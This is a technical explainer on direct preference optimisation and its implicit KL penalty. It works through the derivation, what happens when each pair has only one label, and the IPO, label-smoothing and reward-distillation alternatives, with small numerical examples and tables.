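# Regularisation in DPO-style objectives: why the implicit KL penalty can be sub-optimal

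## How DPO builds in a KL penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, to human judgements. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

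DPO replaces both stages with a single loss on pairs of responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived that loss algebraically from the penalised objective, which is why people commonly say DPO has an "implicit" KL penalty. How well the penalty works in practice depends on the labels, the responses in the data, the starting model and the training procedure.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

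A language model assigns a probability, written π(y|x), to every possible response y to a prompt x. The DPO literature calls this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. To collect preference data, developers sample two responses to the same prompt and have a person or another model pick the better one. The preferred response is called the chosen response, y_w, and the other is the rejected response, y_l. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogue dataset, one of those used in the DPO paper, contains 170,000 conversations, each ending in a labelled pair of responses.

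Labellers disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a label is best treated as a matter of chance. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, does this by supposing that each response has a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes, and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / [exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)] = σ(r₁ − r₂).

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to one half and large positive numbers to values close to one.

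Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, whose rewards are the natural logarithms of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These numbers come from a test problem that *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) used to compare preference losses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with odds of two to one (0.6 to 0.3), a probability of 2/3. The odds are three to one that B beats C and six to one that A beats C. Adding 5 to all three rewards would change none of these odds, because the formula uses only differences between rewards, a property that much of the derivation below relies on.

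### The reference model and the two KL divergences

The reference model, π_ref, is a fixed copy of the model from before preference training. Usually, developers have already fine-tuned it on good example responses. Rafailov and colleagues advise using the model that generated the preference pairs. When that model is unavailable, they first train a substitute on only the chosen responses, so that the data at least resemble what the reference model might generate.

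They give two reasons for keeping the policy near the reference model. First, a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model can get high scores for bad responses. Second, a policy trained only to maximise reward ends up producing the same high-scoring answer repeatedly, and the penalty preserves some variety.

There are two ways to measure the distance, depending on whose responses one averages over:

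reverse KL: KL(π || π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

forward KL: KL(π_ref || π) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · log[π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x)]

Reverse and forward KL are both zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's responses, and forward KL averages over the reference model's. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a trained policy produces A every time. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. Its forward KL is infinite, because the reference model sometimes produces B or C and the policy never does. Reverse KL is infinite when the policy can produce a response that the reference model never would. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the customary labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, which is compatible with concentrating probability on a few high-reward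 responses, and "mode-covering" for forward KL. RLHF and the derivation of DPO use reverse KL.

### From the penalised objective to the DPO loss

For a given prompt, the second stage of RLHF maximises the average reward of the policy's responses minus β times the reverse KL:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π || π_ref).

The positive coefficient β sets how strongly J penalises KL divergence from the reference policy. The usual way to maximise J is reinforcement learning, which samples from the policy at every step, but the problem also has an exact closed-form solution.

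Write the reward as r = β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective becomes

J(π) = −β · Σ_y π(y|x) · log{ π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] }.

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantities π_ref · exp(r/β), except that those quantities do not add up to one. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), turns them into a proper distribution,

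π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and leaves the objective in the form

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π_r).

The policy appears only in the last term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so π_r is the unique maximiser. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the same identity and states that the policies and the reference model must give positive probability to the same responses, and that Z must be finite.

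The optimal policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor exp(r/β) that grows with the reward r, and rescales them to sum to one. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a larger β flattens this factor, which keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model but makes the gains in reward smaller.

For the three responses with β = 1, the products are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Their sum Z is 0.38, and dividing each product by Z gives the optimal policy (0.63, 0.32, 0.05). The table compares this policy with three others.

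| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Reverse KL | Objective J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (reference model) | −1.146 | 0 | −1.146 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | −0.898 | 0.088 | −0.986 |
| 0.63, 0.32, 0.05 (optimum) | −0.824 | 0.144 | −0.968 |
| 1, 0, 0 | −0.511 | 0.916 | −1.427 |

Always answering A earns the most reward but scores lowest overall, because the KL penalty outweighs the extra reward. The preference-proportional policy (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), whose probability ratios equal the preference odds, is not optimal either, because the optimum multiplies those odds by the reference model's probability ratios. Labellers favour A over C by six to one and the reference model favours A over C by two to one, so the optimal policy favours A over C by twelve to one.

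None of this helps directly with a real language model. Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up, and the reward is unknown. DPO gets round both obstacles by reading the formula for π_r backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x, y) = β log[π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The unknown Z is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. In that difference β log Z(x) cancels:

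P(y_w beats y_l) = σ( β log[π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

In the example, with β = 1, the first term of the inverted formula is 0.457 for A, −0.236 for B and −1.335 for C. Each value exceeds the true reward by 0.968, which is −log Z, so the differences between responses equal the differences between their true rewards.

What remains is ordinary statistics. Put the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown optimum π_r, and choose it so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. The quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] now plays the part of the reward, and Rafailov and colleagues call it the implicit reward. Regrouping the four logarithms gives a shorter way to write the result. The policy margin is the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and the reference margin is the same difference under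 the reference model. Their difference is the relative margin,

Δ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)],

and the DPO loss on one pair is

−log σ(βΔ).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ is zero and the loss equals log 2. The loss falls towards zero as Δ grows, and it is large when the policy has moved towards the rejected response relative to the reference model.

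Rafailov and colleagues proved that the change of variables does not restrict which rewards DPO can learn, so long as the reference model gives every response some probability. Reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. Each group of such functions contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π/π_ref).

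### What the finished loss contains

The DPO loss on a pair depends on β and four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy and the reference model. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues takes the preferred-minus-rejected margin under each model, subtracts the reference margin from the policy margin, multiplies by β and applies −log σ. In a comment, they describe β as a "temperature controlling strength of KL penalty", but no line computes a KL divergence. The code could not compute the reverse KL, because that is an average over responses sampled from the current policy, and DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs without sampling any.

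The relative margin does not determine the KL divergence either. The optimum above, (0.63, 0.32, 0.05), and the policy (0.12, 0.87, 0.01) both make A twelve times as likely as C, so they have the same relative margin and the same DPO loss on that pair. However, their reverse KLs are 0.14 and 0.50. The second policy even cuts the probability of the chosen response A from 0.4 to 0.12, which the loss on the pair does not reflect.

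The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model, pushes the probability of each chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The strength of this push is proportional to β · σ(−βΔ), so it weakens as the relative margin Δ grows. Rafailov and colleagues stress the value of this weighting, and found that a cruder loss without it made their model repeat a single word for line after line. But the push never weakens to zero, so Δ can grow without limit unless some examples have contrary labels.

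In the example, six of every seven labels put A above C and one puts C above A. At β = 1 and Δ = log 6, each majority label contributes a gradient with weight 1/7 that increases Δ, and each minority label contributes one with weight 6/7 that decreases it. These gradients cancel across the seven labels, so training settles where σ(Δ) = 6/7, the true preference probability. The reference model determines the policy's margin at this equilibrium, because Δ is measured from the reference margin, but it adds no gradient of its own. If a pair's labels all agree, there is no such equilibrium.

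β also changes its role along the way. It is the price of KL divergence in the objective J, whereas in the finished loss, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, the same symbol merely scales the reference-corrected margin. The link between the two roles is the optimum: for a given preference probability, the resting value of Δ is inversely proportional to β, so doubling β halves it.

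Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, explain that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution and not during optimisation. They offer this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF with an explicit penalty. Descriptions of DPO are often less exact. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, describes the constraint as "implicitly integrated through the use of the reference model". The term "implicit KL penalty" therefore describes where the loss came from. Measuring the actual divergence of a DPO-trained model requires sampling from it.

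In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues compared the reward that DPO and other methods reached at each level of KL. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They made 22 training runs across several methods, with β for DPO ranging from 0.05 to 5, and recorded average reward and reverse KL on test prompts every 100 steps. At every level of KL, DPO reached more reward than PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward. So the derivation can be a good guide to practice, at least on a short and simple task with pairs sampled from the reference model.

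### When DPO and the penalised objective share an optimum

The argument that minimising the DPO loss also maximises J leans on three conditions.

The equivalence assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. If one response always wins, its reward would have to be infinitely higher, so no finite Δ minimises the loss. Hu and colleagues (2025) assume this condition in their result on DPO's optimum and warn that datasets with one label per pair violate it. Raheja and Pochhi mention that Bradley-Terry can also fail when preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), or when groups of labellers have different tastes that no single reward function describes. The condition is sufficient for the equivalence, but DPO can still give useful results without it. In the film review experiment, the classifier's ranking determined every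 label, with no randomness, and DPO still did well.

The pairs must also cover the responses. If a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, exact preference probabilities for A against B and for B against C fix both ratios and, since probabilities add up to one, the whole policy. But a real prompt has more possible responses than anyone could compare, and a dataset holds perhaps two of them. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) traces the "folklore" that DPO equals RLHF to a much stronger assumption, that the implicit reward matches the true reward at every response. Supervised learning gives accuracy on average over responses like those in the data, but no firm guarantee for a response that appears in no pair.

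The last condition is that the policy can take any form. The derivation assumes that the probability of each response can be set independently, but a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so changing one probability also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the same policy as the KL-penalised objective if some setting of the network's parameters expresses the true reward as an implicit reward. Otherwise, DPO finds the nearest reward the network can express, and which reward is nearest depends on how often the dataset compares each pair of responses.

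Their counterexample has three responses, with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter θ that gives them probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. The reference model has θ = 0, so it gives all three equal probability. Raising θ makes the first response more likely than the third, matching their rewards, but it also makes the second response, the best one, less likely. If nearly all comparisons in the data are between the first and third responses, DPO still raises θ. With β = 10 and only that pair in the data, θ is 0.1, the best response's probability falls from 0.33 to 0.30, and average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. Maximising the KL-penalised objective over the same one-parameter family would make θ negative. The example assumes unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the loss in reward comes entirely from the policy's limited flexibility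 and the uneven choice of comparisons.

Training limits such as early stopping also restrict the policy. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) therefore describe the assumption of an arbitrarily flexible policy as one "with non-trivial consequences".

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence also requires the optimum of the penalised objective to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The algebra does not need this condition. By their own formula, the optimum's margin is the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by β, and the DPO loss has its minimum at the same margin, whether that margin is positive or negative. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected response by ten to one and labellers favour the chosen one by two to one. At β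 = 1, the penalised objective and DPO both lead to a policy that still favours the rejected response by five to one. Yang and colleagues have found a real reason to dislike that policy, but the problem originates in KL-penalised reward maximisation rather than in DPO.

The policy can therefore be poor even when the two optima agree. The penalty is too weak if the policy drifts so far from the reference model that its responses get worse, and too strong if it prevents a correction that the preference data supports.

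## Training on one label per pair

A dataset with one label per pair breaks the condition that every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, for example, perhaps eight in ten people would have agreed with a given label, but the dataset contains only that one label for the pair, so the observed preference probability is 1.

### A loss without a minimum

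When each pair has only one label, the DPO loss, −log σ(βΔ), keeps falling as the relative margin Δ grows. At β = 0.1, it is 0.69 when Δ is 0, 0.31 when Δ is 10, 0.007 when Δ is 50 and 0.00005 when Δ is 100. With a larger β, the loss falls sooner but still has no minimum.

If nine labels in ten favour the chosen response, the optimal margin is Δ = ln 9/β, or about 22 at β = 0.1. The policy's odds of producing the chosen response rather than the rejected one are then 3.5 billion times the reference model's. With 99 labels in 100, the optimal margin rises to about 46 at the same β. DPO inherits the figure of 22 from KL-penalised reward maximisation, which has the same optimum when the rewards differ by ln 9. But if the labels are unanimous, the optimal margin is infinite whatever the value of β.

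The reference model does not affect which policies minimise the loss either. Suppose the only label for a prompt puts A above B, and C is a third possible response. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities (1, 0, 0) brings the loss to zero, and so does (0.01, 0, 0.99), because the margin Δ is infinite whenever B has probability zero and A does not. This is true whether the reference model is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) or (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Hu and colleagues (2025) conclude that with such data no value of β puts the optimum between the reference model and the preferences. Real training runs still stop at a finite margin because of the training procedure.

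Hu and colleagues extend the result to other divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function f of the ratio u = π/π_ref over the reference model's responses. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = −log u gives forward KL. A generalisation of DPO called f-DPO starts from a penalised objective with any suitable f-divergence and arrives at the loss

−log σ( β f′[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β f′[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

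where the derivative f′ takes the place of the logarithm. The derivation requires f′ to have an inverse and to be undefined at zero, and for such functions f′(u) goes to minus infinity as u approaches zero. For forward KL, f′(u) is −1/u. Sending the rejected response's probability to zero therefore sends the loss to zero again, whatever the reference model. With forward KL the result is especially odd. The policy's forward KL is then infinite, yet the loss derived from that penalty is at its lowest.

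### IPO and bounded rewards

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to the scale on which DPO measures preference. Its general objective compares each of the policy's responses with a response from the distribution that generated the data. It applies an increasing function Ψ to the probability q that the policy's response wins, averages the result, and subtracts β times the reverse KL.

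When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO correspond to setting Ψ(q) to the log odds, log[q/(1 − q)]. Raising a preference probability q from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log odds, as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. At q = 1 the log odds are infinite, so no finite β can outweigh the gain.

Small samples of preference labels are often unanimous even when people disagree. If four in five people prefer one response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time. A single label is always unanimous, and in this example it favours the less popular response one time in five.

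RLHF uses the same labels, so it should have the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids this because the reward model underfits. Fitting the labels exactly would require infinite rewards, but regularisation and imperfect training keep them finite, so the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. They base this on earlier RLHF practice and report no experiment of their own. If they are right, the penalised objective already has this weakness, and DPO exposes it by removing the separate reward model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) likewise describes the learnt reward function as "an important source of regularisation".

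Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. A response's reward is then its average win rate against responses from the data distribution, which lies between 0 and 1. At the optimum, the relative margin between two responses is the difference between their win rates, divided by β, so it cannot exceed 1/β.

The win rates are unknown, but the labels can stand in for them. Each labelled pair contributes two squared errors: one for the chosen response against the rejected one, with a target of 1/β, and one for the reverse order, with a target of 0. Apart from constants, these add up to

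(Δ − 1/(2β))².

The loss is quadratic in the margin Δ and has its minimum at a finite value. If a share p of the labels favours one response, the optimal margin is Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). At β = 0.1, this is 4 when 90% of the labels favour that response and 5 when all of them do. The optimal margins under DPO are 22 and infinity, respectively.

Part of the gap between 22 and 4 arises because DPO and IPO scale β differently. When preferences are nearly even, DPO's optimum is about four times IPO's at the same β, so DPO at β = 0.1 is fairly compared with IPO at β = 0.025, where IPO's optima are 16 and 20. The difference that remains after this adjustment is that IPO's optimum stays bounded as the labels approach unanimity.

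Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this on bandits, problems with no prompt and only a few possible responses. With two responses, one always preferred, and a uniform reference model, DPO's optimum gives the winner probability 1 at every β. IPO gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10. They also trained policies on three labels that put A above B, B above C and A above C. Each policy had one free parameter per response and trained for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. DPO always converged to a policy that produces only A, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference model when β was large. At β = 1, the IPO loss is lowest when A, B and C have probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

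Hu and colleagues later adapted this set-up for their own bandit tests. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues did not train any language models and left that to future work.

### What a finite margin leaves open

IPO fixes only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that it therefore does not keep each response's probability near its reference value. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the only label prefers A to B, and β = 0.1. The policy can leave C at 0.2 and move nearly all of B's probability to A, or raise C to 0.99 and split the remainder between A and B in the same ratio as before. Both policies have Δ = 5 and an IPO loss of zero, but their reverse KLs are about 0.52 and 1.55. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that IPO has a unique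 optimum only when the data distribution covers every response the reference model can produce, and their appendix gives a similar three-response counterexample.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the constant 1/(2β) is also added to the reference margin. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the policy at IPO's optimum can still favour it.

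A fixed target for every pair can also produce strange results when pairs overlap. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) considers a chain of labels with A above B and B above C. At β = 0.1, IPO sets a margin of 5 for each pair, so the margin between A and C is 10. Adding a label for A over C should strengthen the case for A, but it shrinks that margin to 6.7, the best compromise once A and C also have a target of 5.

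Label smoothing reaches a finite optimum without changing the shape of the loss. It treats every label as wrong with a small probability ε, so the loss on a pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(βΔ) − ε log σ(−βΔ).

The loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, which gives Δ = log[(1 − ε)/ε]/β. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the optimal Δ is 22, the same as if one label in ten had favoured the other response. The table gives the optimal Δ at β = 0.1 for different shares of labels favouring the chosen response.

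| Share of labels | DPO | DPO with smoothing, ε = 0.1 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 15 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 46 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 1 | infinite | 22 | 5 |

When the margin exceeds its optimum, the gradient of the smoothed loss with respect to the margin is at most βε, whereas IPO's gradient grows with the distance from the optimum. With one label per pair, both methods use the same target for near ties and obvious preferences, because the data do not distinguish them.

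### How chosen responses can lose probability

Fisch and colleagues showed that a policy can reach an infinite margin and still almost never produce the chosen response. They assumed that each response has its own parameter and that no response appears in more than one pair. Under those conditions, the optima of the DPO loss are all the policies that give every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some positive probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can therefore go to text that no labeller compared. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which of these policies it may approach.

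Gradient descent may not find the bad optima that exist, so Fisch and colleagues studied training in a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a probability and ignores order. They proved that each step of DPO training either lowers an upper bound on the chosen response's probability or leaves that bound unchanged. The lost probability goes to sequences that repeat whichever word most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one.

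For example, suppose a model ignores context and its vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at the start. The label marks "the cat sat" as preferred to "the dog sat". The shared words cancel in the loss, so training only raises the score of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". But the four probabilities must sum to one, so as "cat" becomes more likely, "the" and "sat" become less likely. The probability of the chosen sentence starts at 0.016 and rises briefly, but by the time Δ reaches 6 it has fallen to 0.002, while that of "cat cat cat" has reached 0.75. A real language model takes context into account and may behave less crudely, but the example shows that the preferred response can become less likely even as the loss keeps falling.

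### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues' correction brings back the separate reward model. They train one on the preference data and then fit the policy to its scores with the loss

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − βΔ)²,

where Δ is now the relative margin of y₁ over y₂. The optimum is the difference in reward divided by β. It is finite because the reward model's outputs are finite, and it can be large for a clear preference and small for a near tie. If the pairs cover all possible responses, this loss has the same optimum as the KL-penalised objective with that reward. IPO belongs to the same family, with a reward of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one.

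Because the reward model may be wrong, a second version uses several reward models and trains the policy to improve on the reference model even according to the least favourable of them. In practice this amounts to fitting the closest reward model and adding a forward KL penalty. Fisch and colleagues also added that penalty, with weight γ, directly to the DPO loss. When they estimated it on the responses in the pairs and held the chosen response's probability fixed, the optimum became Δ = log(β/γ − 1)/β. Label smoothing with ε = γ/β has the same optimum, so β = 0.1 and γ = 0.01 again give Δ ≈ 22. Unlike smoothing, the penalty also raises the loss when both responses become less likely together.

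The experiments compared reward model distillation with DPO and IPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. An oracle reward model relabelled the data and later scored the trained policies. It tended to score longer summaries higher. Each training set had 30,000 pairs and a controlled length bias, with the longer summary preferred in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. When the longer summary was preferred in half the pairs or fewer, every method that distilled a reward model beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases, generally did best. When the longer summary was preferred in more than 60% of pairs, a single distilled reward model did best.

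DPO with only the forward KL penalty also has a finite optimum in the theoretical analysis, but it showed no advantage over the distilled methods, so a finite margin cannot account for the whole gain. Much of the gain seems to come from the reward models, especially from an ensemble whose members do not all share the bias of the training data. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no added bias, the ensemble method beat the starting model only slightly more often than DPO did (65.8% of comparisons against 64.2%). Fisch and colleagues used a validation set to choose among trained models, so these results provide little evidence of how DPO behaves when training continues towards its optimum.

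### How the shape of the loss regularises

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO and IPO in one family, GPO, whose losses have the form f(βΔ), where f slopes downwards at zero. In this version, DPO uses the logistic loss, IPO uses (βΔ − 1)², and a third method, SLiC, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βΔ). The IPO target for Δ is 1/β, twice that of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, so values of β do not carry over directly between the two papers.

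Near the reference model, where Δ is small, a smooth loss averaged over the pairs is approximately

f(0) + f′(0) · β · average(Δ) + ½ f″(0) · β² · average(Δ²).

The middle term is negative when Δ is positive, so it favours the chosen responses. The last term penalises squared relative margins and is the only regularisation in the loss at this order. For DPO, the approximation on one pair is log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8, which has a minimum at Δ = 2/β. However, the approximation holds only near Δ = 0, and the true DPO loss is still falling at Δ = 2/β.

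At larger values of Δ, the effect of the loss depends on the tail of f. The logistic loss keeps pushing Δ up, but more and more weakly. The hinge loss stops pushing once Δ reaches 1/β, and the squared loss pushes Δ back down beyond that point. Tang and colleagues add that a loss with a tail like DPO's behaves reasonably well when labellers disagree, which they consider the normal case. With only one label per pair, the loss does not account for that disagreement.

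The squared penalty and the KL penalty cover different responses. Tang and colleagues showed that gradient steps on the reverse KL and on the squared relative margin have the same direction, provided the pairs are fresh samples from the current policy. But DPO and IPO use pairs from a fixed dataset, so if the policy starts producing responses unlike those in the data, the reverse KL reflects the change and the squared penalty may not. In a toy problem with mixtures of Gaussians, training reduced the squared penalty without the expected fall in KL.

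They then measured the squared penalty and the KL while training language models on a summarisation dataset with human labels, with β between 0.001 and 100. The two rose and fell together at large β, but stopped doing so at small β, as the policy moved away from the reference model. Even in the range where they moved together, the squared penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30, so a modest change on the sampled pairs could accompany a much larger change in the policy's own output.

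### IPO in language models

Tang and colleagues also compared the quality of the summaries at each level of KL. They trained with six losses for 20,000 steps and had an 11-billion-parameter preference model judge checkpoints every 2,000 steps. For every loss, quality first rose with KL and then fell. The peaks were about equally high and came at similar KL, but the squared loss and its truncated variant reached them at a β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. At large β, the squared losses kept the policy nearer the reference model than the logistic loss did, but at small β the losses barely differed. In a separate comparison, a PaLM-2 model judged 2,000 summaries and again rated the losses about equal once β was well chosen.

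IPO can keep a language model closer to the reference model than DPO does at a given β, but DPO with a larger β and a suitable stopping point reached a similar balance of quality and KL divergence. This is consistent with the bandit results, which concern training to convergence, because Tang and colleagues evaluated models throughout training and could pick the best checkpoint.

The argument for bounded rewards is still in use. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts an IPO-style objective, arguing that DPO's unbounded implicit reward can overwhelm the KL term. However, IPO did worse than DPO in a direct comparison from the same year. Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with each method on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo supplied the opposing answers and judged the results. DPO won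 14.6% of comparisons and IPO 11.2%, compared with 6.3% for the model before preference training. After a correction for answer length, the win rates were 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO.

Both methods used the settings that an earlier study had found best, with β = 0.05 for DPO and β = 0.5 for IPO. At β = 0.5, IPO's target is a relative margin of only 1. IPO may therefore have scored lower because its target allowed only a small change from the reference model, rather than because the squared loss is flawed. Win rates alone cannot show which policy stayed closer to the reference model.

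## Two small test problems with known answers

When a pair has enough labels to show how often people disagree, the DPO loss has a finite minimum. Hu and colleagues argue that the policy at that minimum can still be a poor compromise between the reference model and the preferences. They support this with theorems about a broad family of losses and two toy problems whose ideal policies are known in advance.

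The ideal policy here is the preference-proportional one, which assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to responses A, B and C of the running example. A developer who wants the highest reward would choose a different ideal, and much of the disagreement over these results is about which ideal to use.

### A family that covers DPO, IPO and f-DPO

The DPO and IPO losses compare logarithms of π/π_ref, and f-DPO compares another increasing function of that ratio. Hu and colleagues therefore study every loss of the form

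ψ( μ[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − μ[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)], β ),

averaged over the labelled pairs. (They write λ for β.) The function μ can be any increasing function. The function ψ sets the shape of the loss and must be quasi-convex, which means that it has at most one valley. A loss that only ever falls, like DPO's, also qualifies. In the table, z stands for the difference between the two μ terms, which equals Δ when μ is the logarithm.

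| Method | μ(u) | ψ(z, β) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | log u | −log σ(βz) |
| IPO | log u | (z − 1/(2β))² |
| GPO | log u | any convex function of βz that slopes downwards at zero |
| f-DPO | f′(u) | −log σ(βz) |

In all of these losses, the policy appears only as a ratio to the reference model. The theorems below depend on this property and hardly at all on the exact shapes of ψ and μ.

### Keeping what the reference model gets right

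Ideally, preference training would leave the policy alone on prompts where the reference model already does well and improve it on the others. According to Theorem 3.1 of Hu and colleagues, no loss in the family can do both, under these assumptions:

- The prompts fall into two groups. On good prompts the reference model equals the preference-proportional policy, and on bad prompts it does not.
- Labellers compare only one pair of responses for each prompt.
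- Their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with every probability strictly between 0 and 1.
- At least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability.

If minimising the loss brings the policy closer to the ideal on the bad prompts, it must also move the policy away from the ideal on at least one good prompt.

Suppose a share p of the labels favours the first response in a pair, and let z compare the first response with the second. The average loss on that pair is p ψ(z) + (1 − p) ψ(−z). The reference model enters this expression only through z, so the best value of z depends on p and β but not on whether the reference model was right. The policy keeps the reference model's odds only if z is zero. Preserving the good prompt requires z = 0 and improving the bad prompt requires some other value, so the objective cannot do both when the two prompts have the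 same p.

For example, suppose labellers favour one response over another by two to one on both prompts, so the ideal odds are 2:1. The reference model has these odds on the good prompt and the reverse, 1:2, on the bad one. DPO multiplies the reference odds by 2^(1/β) on both. At β = 0.5 that factor is 4, which brings the bad prompt's odds to the ideal 2:1 but pushes the good prompt's to 8:1. At β = 10 the factor is 1.07, so the odds on both prompts stay close to the reference model's.

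The theorem sets no minimum on the damage, as the case of β = 10 shows. It also needs its last assumption, which Hu and colleagues left out of the formal statement in their 2024 version. If labellers split evenly on every good prompt, the DPO objective does not push the policy to change there, and DPO can still correct the policy on bad prompts where the split is uneven.

The experiment on preservation used two prompts, each with three possible responses.

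| | Ideal policy | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompt | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Bad prompt | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

Hu and colleagues generated labels from the ideal policies and sampled the two prompts equally often. The policy had six parameters, one for each response to each prompt, so training on one prompt could not affect the other. They trained it to convergence with DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, over a range of β values. On the good prompt, all three losses moved the policy further from the ideal as β fell. Only Hu and colleagues' own loss, which adds the penalty as a separate term, kept the error on the good prompt negligible while improving on the reference model for the bad prompt.

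The formula for DPO's optimum, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z, gives the policies that exact training would reach.

| β | Good prompt | Bad prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62, 0.29, 0.09 | 0.61, 0.19, 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.64, 0.15, 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.67, 0.11, 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.9995, 0.0005, 0.0000 | 0.7498, 0.0002, 0.2499 |

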